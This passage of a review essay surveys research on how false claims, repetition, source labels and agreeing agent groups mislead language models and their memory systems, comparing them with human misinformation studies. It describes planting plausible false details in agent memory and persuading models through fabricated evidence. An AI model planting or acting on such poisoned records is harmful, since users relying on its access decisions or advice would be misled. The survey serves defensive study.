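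Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, asked more directly about belief. They had models rate 4,800 false claims, based on real news stories, from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The models rated the claims alone, with fabricated evidence made by an earlier method, and with evidence that other language models had revised over several rounds to make it more convincing. The average ratings from GPT-5 were:

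| Kind of false claim | No evidence | Earlier method | Revised evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt falsehood | 1.19 | 1.26 | 2.86 |
| True context with invented details | 1.70 | 1.61 | 3.65 |
| Subtle distortion | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |

The plausibility of both the claim and the evidence affected the ratings. Subtle distortions received higher ratings than overt falsehoods, with or without evidence. Less convincing evidence barely changed the ratings or lowered them. However, the revised evidence raised all three ratings by similar amounts, between 1.67 and 1.97 points. GPT-5's ratings then leaned towards belief for the subtle claims but remained slightly on the side of disbelief for the overt ones.

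Wan and colleagues report that belief scores rose by an average of 93% across the models tested. That figure is hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1, so moving one step up from "strongly disbelieve" is a 100% increase. But the evidence also led the models to replace a cautious recommendation, such as waiting for confirmation, with a riskier one in 29% of cases. People might have done no better, since experts who reviewed the evidence judged 89.5% of it credible.

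Added detail alone can make a falsehood more persuasive. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on questions about facts such as national capitals, after giving them a false answer. Replacing a single false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) that elaborated on it made every model more likely to give the false answer. The median increase in probability was 0.19, with increases ranging from 0.01 to 0.57.

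### Words that become more likely

A more basic effect seems to be stronger for implausible details. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in their context, even a random one, which they call contextual entrainment. For example, after reading that Japan is in Asia, a model becomes more likely to say that Greece is in Asia. The effect was stronger when the context was false. Reading that Japan is in Africa raised the score for "Africa" more than the true sentence raised the score for "Asia".

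This does not mean that models prefer implausible claims. The false sentence was about Japan and the question about Greece, so the model could not adopt the false claim as its answer. The words also started with probabilities typically between 0.00001 and 0.001. Context could multiply these by 10 to 100, but a word that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 will still rarely be the answer. Niu and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, all much weaker than today's leading models. Their result suggests that merely mentioning a falsehood has some effect, which the model's other knowledge may outweigh.

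### Do the studies conflict?

Most of the disagreement comes from what the models had to do.

| Study | The model's task | Effect of implausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Zou | Choose what to write to memory | It left out text that clearly did not belong |
| Wu and colleagues | Answer with the help of a document | It adopted large errors less often |
| Sun and colleagues | Ignore a passage and use its own knowledge | Absurd passages misled it less |
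| Wan and colleagues | Rate a claim | It gave overt falsehoods lower ratings, but evidence raised them too |
| Mo and colleagues | Draw a conclusion from clinical trials | Little effect once it had the trial reports |
| Niu and colleagues | Complete a sentence | False context raised the scores of its words more than true context did |

Sun and colleagues provide the best evidence for this explanation, because they kept the facts the same and changed the task. When models only had to copy a sentence from the passage, plausibility made little difference, and some models did slightly better with absurd passages. When the models had to ignore the passage, absurd passages did less harm than plausible ones.

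The task does not explain everything, though. Sun and colleagues also told models to answer only from the passage, much as Mo and colleagues did. GPT-5.2 was still about 31 points less accurate with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with its knowledge, so it seems to have resisted the absurd ones even when it was supposed to follow them. The models in the medical study hardly resisted. One possible reason, in line with the rule for the odds, is that several detailed trial reports are stronger evidence than one strange passage. Another is that the two studies used different models. No experiment has varied both the absurdity of a claim and the strength of its evidence in the same memory system.

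For an agent's memory, the difference between tasks matters most when the agent writes an entry. An agent summarising a document is supposed to report the document's contents, so it may record an absurd claim as readily as a sensible one. Once consolidation drops the source, the claim appears in later sessions as a plain fact.

Once a false detail is in memory, it may be too late to rely on the model to reject it. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested models whose only source was a memory shared between agents. When the only relevant record was false, they stated it as fact in 97–99% of cases, depending on the model. When the memory held a true record and a single false one, they gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 cases and both answers in another 29%. These rates do not show how a false record's plausibility affects whether models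 use it.

### Why private facts are hard to protect this way

A model can compare a claim about a private fact only with its general expectations, and many values fit those. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has no record of Dana's access and considers "read-only" 40% likely and "administrator" 30% likely. A document that is weak evidence for "administrator" (L = 2) then gives odds of (0.3 / 0.4) × 2 = 1.5 in favour of "administrator", or a 60% chance. A reliable record of her read-only access would raise q and lower p, so the document would need to be much stronger evidence to have the same effect.

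An attacker can choose a plausible false detail, so a filter that looks for odd claims would mostly catch accidents and careless attacks. It would miss planted fragments that look harmless individually, and it would block surprising facts that are true, such as Dana's sudden promotion to head of the company.

Errors that pass such a filter can be serious. In the olanzapine example, GPT-4o ignored a dose of 300 mg but accepted 45 mg, which is 50% above the maximum. For doses, payment limits and access rights, an agent should check a changed value against its source even if the new value looks reasonable.

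A direct test could use invented colleagues who can each spend up to $500 without approval. Researchers would plant false limits of $600, $5,000 or $5 million in otherwise identical sentences, with supporting documents for half of them, and leave other colleagues' limits unchanged as controls. They would then record separately what the agent saved and what it later used. If agents judge plausibility when they save a fact, they should save the $5 million limit least often. If they judge it only when they use the fact, they should save all three amounts equally often and ignore the largest one later, which would leave an absurd record in memory that other agents could read.

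## Remembering where a fact came from

A plausible false detail looks much like a true one, so its source may be the only reason to doubt it. A witness who remembers that a detail, such as a screwdriver, came from a newspaper report can leave it out of a police statement. Similarly, an agent that has recorded which document it got Dana's administrator status from can check the access system before letting her delete anything.

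People monitor the sources of their memories all the time. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives the example of deciding whether you took your medicine or only thought about taking it. Mistakes range from trivial, such as telling a joke to the person who told it to you, to very serious, such as mistaking a dream of abuse for a real childhood event.

### How people work out a source

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out what is now the leading theory of how people work out where a memory came from. In this theory, people infer the source from the memory's qualities rather than retrieving a stored label. These qualities include its visual detail, the apparent time and place of the event, the feelings that come with it, and any traces of their own thinking. Someone who saw a hammer usually remembers its colour and position, while someone who imagined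 one is more likely to remember the effort of imagining it. If these clues aren't enough, people rely on rougher ones, such as how familiar the item feels.

The framework implies that people will make more mistakes when memories from two sources have similar qualities. For example, a reader who vividly pictures a screwdriver while reading about it forms a memory that resembles a memory of seeing one. Nuest (1993), in *And That's the Way It Was?*, found some support for this. People with strong visual imagery remembered a picture better than others but were also more vulnerable to misleading suggestions about it.

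Sources are also hard to separate when two of them contributed to the same item. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) had 184 people think of solutions to problems and write a sentence about each one, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say where each idea and each sentence came from. When the chatbot had helped with the idea but the person had written the sentence alone, the odds of naming the idea's source correctly were 95% lower than when the person had done both alone. As a hypothetical example, if someone was right 90% of the time when they had done both alone, lowering those 9-to-1 odds by 95% would give odds of 0.45 to 1, or a 31% chance of being right.

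Using the chatbot for both steps did less harm than these odds would suggest, so the mixture itself seems to have caused part of the problem. People also overestimated their accuracy about the sources of ideas by 12%. An agent's memory manager creates similar mixtures whenever it rewrites a document in its own words, although an agent could record where each part came from.

### Asking people about the source

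If people infer sources only when they need to, asking about the source should reduce the misinformation effect. Lindsay and Johnson tested this in 1989, in two experiments that Nuest describes. People looked at a picture and then read a text about it. For half of them, the text mentioned objects that were not in the picture. Some people then answered yes or no to whether each object had been in the picture. The others had to say whether each object had been in the picture, the text, both or neither.

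People who took the yes-or-no test showed a misinformation effect, and people who took the source test did not. The misled people therefore still had information about where the objects came from, but the yes-or-no question didn't lead them to use it. People can answer "yes" just because an object feels familiar, but to choose between a picture and a text they have to search their memory for clues about the source.

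A simpler explanation was that people taking the yes-or-no test knew they had only read about an object but said "yes" anyway because they interpreted the question loosely. So in the second experiment, Lindsay and Johnson asked whether people remembered seeing the object. They also removed from the source test any instructions that could have warned people about objects that were only in the text. The results were the same. *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports the same pattern in 128 older people, with a misinformation effect on the yes-or-no test but none on the source test.

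Lindsay and Johnson tested people with no delay, so these results might not apply to real witnesses, who often testify long after the event. Nuest therefore repeated the second experiment with a delay of a week. The source test still prevented the misinformation effect.

But knowing the source of a suggestion doesn't always stop people from believing it. Higham (1998), in *Believing details known to have been suggested*, showed people a video of a staged armed robbery and then asked them misleading questions about it. On the final test, they said whether each object was only in the video, only in the questions, or in both. They could also answer that they didn't remember the object, or that they knew it had been there but were unsure of the source, so nobody had to guess the source.

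When the test came an hour after the misleading questions, people were no more likely to say "only in the video" about suggested objects than about others. They seem to have remembered reading about the suggested objects. But they still often answered "both", which means they remembered the source correctly and wrongly believed they had also seen the object. A newspaper report of a robbery usually describes things that were there, so remembering that you read about an object doesn't rule out having seen it too.

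After 48 hours, people more often attributed objects suggested by the misleading questions to the video alone. Higham's second experiment traced this change to the time between the questions and the test, not the time between the video and the questions. *Why misinformation is more likely to be recognised over time* also found that people linked misinformation to the original event more often after a longer interval.

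It isn't clear why Nuest found no such effect after a week. Lindsay and Johnson's source test also offered "both" as an answer, so that option can't explain the difference. Nuest used a single picture and a text, while Higham used a video and misleading questions, and either difference could matter. The safest conclusion is that asking people about the source often helps, but the benefit may not last and doesn't extend to details they believe they encountered twice.

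### Labels in an agent's memory

An agent's memory store can hold the provenance of each fact, which is a record of who or what supplied it and when, so the agent doesn't have to infer sources in this way. The entry on Dana could include her read-only access, the system that confirmed it and the date of the check. These details won't become less exact over time.

A source label helps only if the memory manager saves it, the search returns it with the fact, and the model takes it into account. If consolidation drops the label, the model has to guess the source from a bare sentence such as "Dana has administrator access", which contains far fewer clues than a witness's memory of a scene. Even when the label is available, the model has to decide how much to trust the source.

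None of the agent studies described below repeats Lindsay and Johnson's comparison, although it would be easy to run. Researchers could give two copies of an agent the same memory store, some of it false. They would ask one copy whether Dana can delete customer records, and ask the other the same question after having it say where its information about her access came from. If the human result carries over to agents, the second copy should repeat fewer planted facts, but only where the store still contains their sources.

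### Words a model read and words it made up

An agent also needs to judge whether a statement it remembers came from itself or from outside. Psychologists call this reality monitoring. If an agent guesses Dana's access level and later mistakes the guess for something the user said, it may save the guess as a fact from the user.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a task from research on people. In half the trials, a model received a pair of words and copied out the second. In the other half, it received one word and generated the second. It then had to identify whether the second word had been supplied or generated. The study tested six models, four of them versions of Gemma 3 with 12 or 27 billion parameters and two of them Llama models.

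In the first experiment, the models judged where each word came from soon after it appeared, either in the same reply or a few turns later. All six models recognised their own words 100% of the time, which was easy because the word was still in the text just above. They were less reliable with supplied words, mainly because they sometimes wrote a different word instead of copying the one supplied. Llama 3.3 70B identified 94% of supplied words when it did everything in one reply and 100% when the steps were separate. The smaller Gemma 3 12B identified only 48% with separate steps.

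The second experiment delayed the questions about sources until the models had worked through 10 or 20 pairs. The advantage reversed. Without feedback, the models correctly identified 76% of supplied words but only 38% of their own.

This sounds as if the models had forgotten their own words, but much of the difference comes from a tendency to answer "supplied". They gave that answer for 76% of the supplied words and also for 62% of their own. A standard measure separates the ability to tell two sources apart from a preference for one answer:

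d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of supplied words that a model labels "supplied", and F is the share of its own words that it labels "supplied". The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A model that can't distinguish the two sources has H = F, so its d′ is 0 however often it answers "supplied". A model with a d′ of 2 and no bias toward either answer labels about 84% of each kind of word correctly.

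The average shares give a d′ of about 0.4, which is very low. Most of the models were close to 0. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with 2.0 for the shorter lists and 1.6 for the longer ones. One version of Gemma 3 27B labeled all of its own words as supplied in 376 of 400 runs. In tasks like this, people also often mistake words they imagined for words they saw, but they usually do better than chance.

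In other runs, the researchers told the models after each answer whether it was right. Both scores then came to about 57%. But the average over both kinds of word had already been 57% without feedback, so feedback made the models less biased but no more accurate. Gemma 3 12B started to give the wrong answer more often than the right one. On the shorter lists, Llama 3.3 70B became slightly better at telling the sources apart, but it now tended to be more confident when it was wrong. An agent that saved only the memories whose source it was confident about might therefore save the wrong ones.

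The conversation should have contained the information the models needed to tell supplied words from invented ones. Each supplied word appeared in the user's turn and again in the model's copy, while each invented word appeared only in the model's turn, so a program could have sorted them perfectly. Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at the software's default, which means some models may not have had access to the earliest turns. Otherwise, the models failed to use information they had.

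All six are small or older open models, well behind the leading ones of late 2026, and their results differ so much that it is risky to predict how a newer model would do. The delay also lasted only part of one conversation and didn't involve a memory store. The simplest precaution for a developer is to have ordinary software record whose turn each statement came from, instead of relying on the model's memory.

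### Sources that the memory system loses

Jiaqi Ding and Guorong Wu tested complete memory systems in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*. Their test suite, MemProbe, contains 56 invented histories, each with about 22 sessions followed by four questions. In each history, a fact appears early, something later challenges it, and unrelated conversations surround both. For example, a tool reports a program's port number, and an out-of-date tool result later gives a different one.

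The agent should accept the new value in some histories and keep the old one in others, so a system can't do well by always updating or never updating. The histories fall into four groups of 14. The first group deals with misinformation, such as a rumour or a claim the assistant invented. The second tests interference, in which a true update and a similar but irrelevant fact compete with the original. The third tests reinforcement, in which the original fact has had repeated support before the challenge. The fourth tests what happens when someone brings up the old fact just before the new information arrives.

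Six memory systems processed the sessions in order, and Gemini 3 Flash then answered the questions from what each system returned. For comparison, it also answered them from the full text of all the sessions. The first four columns of figures are percentages of correct answers, and the last two count errors on questions about a fact's source.

| System | Misinformation | Interference | Reinforcement | Source and status | Source missing from the retrieved memory | Source present but misread |
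|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 91.1 | 82.1 | 91.1 | 66.1 | – | – |
| A-MEM | 85.7 | 82.1 | 96.4 | 64.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cognee | 80.4 | 80.4 | 85.7 | 64.5 | 1 | 9 |
| LangMem | 66.1 | 60.7 | 69.6 | 46.8 | 10 | 9 |
| Graphiti | 60.7 | 53.6 | 75.0 | 41.9 | 11 | 8 |
| MemoryOS | 55.4 | 66.1 | 57.1 | 33.9 | 13 | 9 |
| Mem0 | 46.4 | 41.1 | 33.9 | 17.7 | 20 | 7 |

The "source and status" questions asked who or what had supplied a value, or whether a conflicting value had been accepted and applied to the fact. Even with the full text, the model got a third of them wrong, so some of the difficulty comes from reading. But four of the six systems did much worse than that, even though the same model answered the questions each time.

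Ding and Wu therefore went through the errors on source questions by hand. In some cases, the source was absent from the memory that the system returned, so no model could have recovered it. In others, the source was there but the model misread it. Each system had between 6 and 9 misread sources, while the number of missing sources ranged from 1 to 20. Systems that compressed conversations more heavily lost more sources.

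The model misread similar numbers of sources from each system's memory, but at different rates. Mem0 was missing 20 sources, which left fewer to misread, so its 7 errors represent a higher rate than A-MEM's 6. Good records also help less when the model reads them poorly. When the weaker Qwen3-32B answered from the same stored memories, A-MEM's accuracy over the whole suite fell from 88.4% to 72.8%, while Mem0's stayed at 41.5%.

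The six systems rank in the same order on misinformation as on source questions, except that the top two tie on sources. This is weak evidence that keeping the source protects against misinformation, because the misinformation score itself includes questions about sources. Systems that did well on one part of the suite also tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.93 between the four parts, so better storage in general could explain both results. Each part also has only 56 questions, so one answer changes a score by almost 2 points.

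MemProbe's misinformation score also doesn't measure the misinformation effect, because the test has no matched control items and a system can lose points for rejecting a true update as well as for accepting a false one. A separate breakdown is closer to what human studies test. In histories where the agent should have kept the old value, the systems answered between 12% and 45% of the questions wrongly. Mem0 did worst, but it got 71% wrong when it should have accepted an update, so its main problem was poor memory rather than a tendency to accept false updates.

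When the model had the full text, it did worst on interference, getting 18% of answers wrong, so similar facts can confuse a model even when nothing is missing. On reinforcement, A-MEM scored 96.4%, answering three more questions correctly than the model with the full text. Graphiti also had its best score there, but Mem0 had its worst. Whether repetition protects a system's memories, as it does people's, seems to depend on whether the system keeps the repetitions or reduces them to one short statement. The reinforcement score doesn't measure this directly, because it also covers histories in which strong new evidence should have overturned the well-supported fact.

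Keeping the original text helps with sources. A plain search over complete stored sessions reached 64.5% accuracy on the source and status questions, equal to the best memory systems, although it was much less accurate overall. It often failed when the evidence was spread over several sessions. In 12 histories, one session gave the reason or source for a change and another gave the new value. The search answered 29% of the questions about these histories correctly, compared with 79% for the rest. When the researchers supplied the right sessions, accuracy on these histories rose to 90%. A search can miss a label in a separate record in the same way, so it is safer to store the source in the same record as the fact.

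### A true preference stored for the wrong person

A memory system can accurately record who supplied a statement but lose track of whom the statement is about. In *Is it my preference?*, Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that read each other's posts on a shared platform. When a post truthfully described what another agent's user preferred, the agents that read it often stored the preference as their own user's.

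Suppose an agent at one company posts, perhaps truthfully, that its user likes to give new colleagues administrator access. If an agent at another company reads the post and saves "the user likes to give new colleagues administrator access", its memory now contains a false statement about its own user.

The researchers examined how three memory systems stored the preferences from 125 such posts:

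| Memory system | Assigned to the agent's own user | Assigned to the agent's own user, but with the other agent named | Assigned correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 78.1% | 3.6% | 18.3% |
| A-MEM | 75.7% | 15.8% | 8.6% |
| Hindsight | 99.0% | 0% | 1.0% |

A-MEM was the best system in MemProbe, so good general scores don't rule out this error. The rates apply to posts that the researchers designed to cause confusion. When they presented the preferences more plainly, Mem0 assigned more than 90% of them correctly.

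Assigning a preference to the wrong user strongly affected which of several similar tools an agent chose for tasks such as finding a job or checking the weather. With A-MEM, an agent chose the preferred tool 95.6% of the time when the retrieved entry assigned the preference to its own user, and 9.1% of the time when the entry assigned it correctly. For Hindsight, the figures were 92.7% and 8.5%. The entries may have differed in other ways, but a gap of more than 80 points suggests that whose preference it was strongly influenced the models' choices. Naming the other agent in the entry helped little if the preference was still assigned to the wrong user. Agents with A-MEM followed such entries 90% of the time.

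Provenance systems miss this error because the information they record is correct. On the test platform, every post had a label naming the agent that wrote it, and the label stayed attached during storage and retrieval. The label showed who had published the preference but not who held it. Checking the content doesn't help much either, since the post contains no false claim. A model that reviewed the posts for attacks judged all of these posts harmless, but flagged posts that used the method of Pulipaka and colleagues, which invents preferences for the user of the agent reading the post.

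Adding a second label for the person a statement is about doesn't help if the system has misunderstood who that person is. Bu and colleagues tried something close to this to find out where the error arose. They told each memory system to mark every entry as "my owner" or "other" while writing it. Mem0 marked 92.4% of the entries as its own user's, and A-MEM and Hindsight marked all of them that way. The systems had evidently misunderstood whose preference they were recording.

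In Lindsay and Johnson's experiments, asking about the source removed the misinformation effect, but here, asking about the owner did not prevent the error. The two questions came at different stages. The human participants answered from memories that still held clues to the source, which they could use once asked. The memory systems answered while interpreting the post, when they had already misidentified the other user as their own.

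A stricter rule would save something as the user's preference only if it appears in a message from the user. Ordinary software can check that without interpreting the text. The rule would have kept these preferences out, but it would also miss real ones that the user had written in a document or an email. It would not block requests from the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found, because those arrive as messages from the user.

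## Named sources, repetition and agreement

An agent whose memory keeps every source label still has to decide which source to believe. Suppose the access system lists Dana's access as read-only, but three documents call her an administrator. The agent could consider who made each claim, how often the claim appears, or how many people established it independently. These cues can conflict. If two of the documents were copied from the third, the administrator claim appears three times but has only one source.

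### Distrusted sources, repeated suggestions and other witnesses

People are much less affected by false details when they have a reason to distrust the source. Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory Pragmatic Constraints*, showed 106 students slides of a car accident, then asked some of the students questions that assumed four things the slides had not shown, such as bushes on a corner. Some of those questioned this way also read that the questions came from the lawyer of the driver who caused the accident.

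Two days later, students who had received the misleading questions with no named source reported seeing an average of 0.94 of the four false details. Those who thought the questions came from the lawyer reported 0.54, and those whose questions had not mentioned the details reported 0.43. Naming the lawyer therefore reduced the misinformation effect from 0.51 details to 0.11.

A second experiment, with 111 high school students, used a written account containing three false details. Students reported an average of 1.11 of them when the account came from a bystander and 0.78 when it came from the driver at fault, compared with 0.58 when the account contained no false details. The effect of the distrusted source did not differ reliably from zero in either experiment, but each experiment had only 37 people in that group, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

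Distrust of the source didn't change the students' answers about things that really were in the slides, so they were not simply answering "no" more often. Dodd and Bradshaw argue that listeners take into account what a speaker knows and wants. Everyone learned about the source before reading the false details, so the experiments don't show whether discrediting a source afterwards would work as well.

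Repetition strengthens a false suggestion. Zaragoza and Mitchell (1996), in *Repeated Exposure to Suggestion and the Creation of False Memories*, showed people a video of a burglary and then asked questions that mentioned some false details once and others three times. People were more likely to falsely remember seeing the details mentioned three times. This resembles the illusory truth effect, except that repetition changed what people remembered seeing, not just what they believed.

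Witnesses can also pick up false details from each other. In *Memory Conformity*, Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) had pairs of people watch videos of the same event that differed in some details, so each person saw things the other had not. The pairs discussed the event, then each person took a memory test alone, and 71% reported details they had learned only from their partner. After the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh was murdered in 2003, witnesses waiting together in a room discussed what they had seen and influenced each other's descriptions, which did not match the killer.

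An agent that counts three copies of a document as three confirmations makes the same mistake as a detective who hears the same account from witnesses who have talked to each other and counts them as separate sources.

### How language models rank sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how the source of a claim affects language models. They used 13 open models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. The test had 7,440 pairs of tables, each pair about the same fictional person, building, company or other subject. The two tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. Because the subjects were invented, a model couldn't know the answer from training. When the tables had no sources, the models chose the original and altered details about equally often.

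The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources of four types: government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users. They measured the change in the probability that the model gave to an answer:

preference = P(answer A, with sources) − P(answer A, without sources)

Suppose a model without sources gives a probability of 0.55 to a birth date in 1986 and 0.45 to one in 1987. When a civil registry supplies the first date and a social media user the second, the probability of the first rises to 0.75. The model's preference for the registry is 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any bias the model already had toward that date or the first table. Schuster and colleagues also presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

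All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked as having no source. Overall, the models ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, with individuals and social media users below them. Eleven of the models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

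Asking a model which source it trusts does not reliably predict its choices. The researchers compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour in 195 cases. In 139 of them, the stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour but stronger, and in 38 it was the opposite.

### Repeating a weak source

To find out whether agreement or mere repetition could overcome this ranking, Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against information from social media users. They presented the social media version in three ways and measured how far the models' preferences moved from where they had been with one table on each side:

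| Social media version | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables, from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table, naming both users | 6.2 points |

Two identical tables made all 13 models prefer the social media version, even when both came from the same user. The models still preferred the government's version when a single table appeared under the names of two users who agreed. A second copy of the table had about five times the effect of a second name.

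This is nearly the opposite of how the evidence should count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two possible answers, that the agency is right 90% of the time and that each user is right 70% of the time. If k users independently contradict the agency, the odds in favour of their answer are

odds = (0.7 / 0.3)ᵏ × (0.1 / 0.9)

An answer given by one user then has a 21% chance of being right, compared with 38% if two users give it independently and 59% if three do. The chance stays at 21% if one user posts the claim three times, or if two other users copy it without checking, even though three names then support it. Only independent observations raise the chance, and counting copies or names doesn't reliably show how many there are.

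Schuster and colleagues compare the models' behaviour with the illusory truth effect, in which repetition can also outweigh a source's credibility for people. The comparison is loose, because the models saw both copies at once and chose immediately, whereas people in such studies usually judge a statement they have encountered before. Sources still influenced the models somewhat. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither side had a named source.

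An agent's memory can create this kind of repetition by itself, because summaries and notes about the agent's own actions can turn one false claim about Dana into several records.

### Training a model to ignore copies

Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the problem, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore retrained one of the smallest models, Gemma-3-4B. They kept an unchanged copy of the model as a teacher and trained another copy, the student, to match the teacher's answers. The student saw some examples with a repeated table and some without, but the teacher always saw the version without repetition. In simplified form, the training minimised

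loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

where D measures the difference between two sets of answer probabilities. The 0.2 term keeps the student's original preferences, and the 0.8 term teaches it to give the same answer when a table appears twice. A further 200 training steps used only the part that preserves the original preferences.

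The training examples came from 12 fictional subjects and used only newspapers and individuals as sources. The researchers tested the student on the other 361 subjects, with government agencies and social media users as sources, and added an instruction to consider credibility. In conflicts between a government agency and a table with no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6. When nothing was repeated, the model's preference for the agency fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. In conflicts between agencies and social media users, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for agencies rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

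The student also treated two separate tables from different users more like a single table naming both users. This is an improvement if the users copied each other, but a model trained this way might undervalue independent reports that happen to use the same words. The training examples did not teach it to distinguish copied reports from independent ones, and the tables contained no information that would have let it do so.

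In such a simple test, deleting duplicate tables would have worked as well as retraining. Real documents are harder to handle because two people can make the same claim in different words, and deleting one version may remove real support for the claim. A memory system could instead store the claim once, with a list of its sources and a note of where each source got it.

### What the forced choice leaves out

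The models had to pick one of two answers without reasoning first. In another version of the test, they could also choose "Can't be answered", which would usually have been sensible, but when the tables had named sources, nine of the 13 models gave this option an average probability of about 12% or less. Eleven models still ranked the four types of source in the same order as before, so the ranking isn't only a result of forcing the models to choose. The researchers didn't test repetition in this version, so it doesn't show whether a model that could decline to answer would still follow the repeated table.

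All the models are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, which can reason at length before answering. The invented sources also had no expertise or track record. In a 1951 experiment, Americans trusted the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines, even though he was an individual and *Pravda* an institution. The models were given both versions, so the results concern only how models use information, not how they write or retrieve memories.

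### Trust in the user

Chat models also receive a less obvious cue about sources, a label that marks each piece of text as coming from the user or from the assistant, which is the model itself. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, studied how this label and instruction tuning affect how readily a model accepts false claims. Instruction tuning is the further training that teaches a model to follow requests.

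Researchers gave six models a paragraph supporting a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The paragraph appeared in the same user message as the question, in a separate user message, or in an earlier assistant reply. They counted how often a model switched to the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without the paragraph.

Five of the six models, including GPT-4o, switched more often when the false paragraph came from the user than when it came from the assistant. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B. A separate user message misled all six more easily than a paragraph in the same message as the question. The difference was 5–8 percentage points for most models and averaged 22 for Mistral-7B.

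Han and colleagues checked whether instruction tuning was responsible by repeating the test on the base versions of four of the models. Text from the assistant misled all four base versions most easily, but after instruction tuning, three of the models were most easily misled by the user. With longer false passages, the gap between the user and the assistant usually narrowed, and in some models it reversed. A simple warning about misinformation helped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but made no significant difference to the four open models.

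An assistant often has good reason to defer to its user, who knows better than any document whether they like short reports. But the user may be mistaken about Dana's access, and a message marked as the user's may contain text that somebody else wrote. When Gao and colleagues tested stored falsehoods, claims from the user were slightly less effective than those from tools or other agents, so the pattern Han and colleagues found may not hold once claims are stored. A memory system might change how much a model relies on a record by inserting it into the user's part of the conversation instead of the assistant's, but this has not been tested.

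### When personal records disagree

An agent's records can also conflict without anyone planting misinformation. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test from 541 such conflicts in the lives of 40 invented people. In 227 of the conflicts, two to four sources disagreed. In one example, a user asks which documents to gather for an insurance claim on damaged equipment. The written policy requires one kind of filing, but someone has mentioned an exception, and it is unclear whether that person had the authority to allow it.

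The records in these cases do not contain enough information to settle the conflict, so a good response has to recognise the disagreement, explain it, avoid sounding too certain, ask for the missing information and stay faithful to the records. Two other language models acted as judges and scored each response from 0 to 4 on each of these five criteria, for a maximum of 20. On conflicts between sources, the five models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 11.9 from one judge and 11.6 from the other.

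The models were better at noticing conflicts than at acting on them, and every model did worst at asking for the missing information. An agent that notices two conflicting records of Dana's access may therefore still let her delete the data.

In those tests, the models received all the relevant records. Yang and colleagues also tested memory systems that had to extract the records from long conversations. Letta kept the complete conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-MEM in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%. These figures cover all 541 cases, including conflicts between different situations or times in a person's life. Mem0 did better than A-MEM here but much worse in the MemProbe tests, so how well a system keeps one kind of information may be a poor predictor of how well it keeps another.

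One simple approach is a fixed rule, such as always trusting the official record. The researchers tested one, and it chose a single answer in all 227 conflicts between sources. They had written these cases so that no single answer was justified, so the scoring was bound to count against the rule. In ordinary use, such a rule would often be right, and repeating a rumour would not change its answer, because ten copies would still rank below one official record.

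As an alternative, Yang and colleagues had the model choose an action before writing its answer. The options were to commit to an answer, give conditional advice, ask a question, check a source, postpone the decision or suggest a reversible step. All three models tested then showed a more appropriate level of caution, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also covered less of the relevant information, so its overall performance hardly changed.

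A practical compromise would be to rank sources separately for each kind of fact. The access system would outrank the user on Dana's permissions, and the user would outrank every other source on the user's own preferences. If the top-ranked source for a fact were missing or out of date, the agent would ask before doing anything it couldn't undo. None of the cases involved a deliberately planted falsehood, so they are only indirect evidence about planted facts.

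### Groups of agents that agree on a falsehood

Many agents now work in teams, where they can mislead each other as human witnesses do. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* tested 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered alone, then read a conversation in which other agents supported the same wrong answer. The main measure was the share of originally correct answers that became wrong.

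In one version, the other agents all agreed with each other. In another, each had a role: one proposed the false answer, and others added invented details, claimed that everyone agreed, spoke as an expert, or expressed doubts before being won over. Assigning roles made the group more persuasive for nine of the 13 models. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 15.5% of its correct answers after simple agreement and 35.2% when the agents had roles, while GPT-4o changed 46.0% and 56.0%. The roles combined several cues, including expertise, extra detail and a pretended change of mind, so the comparison doesn't show which cues made the group more persuasive.

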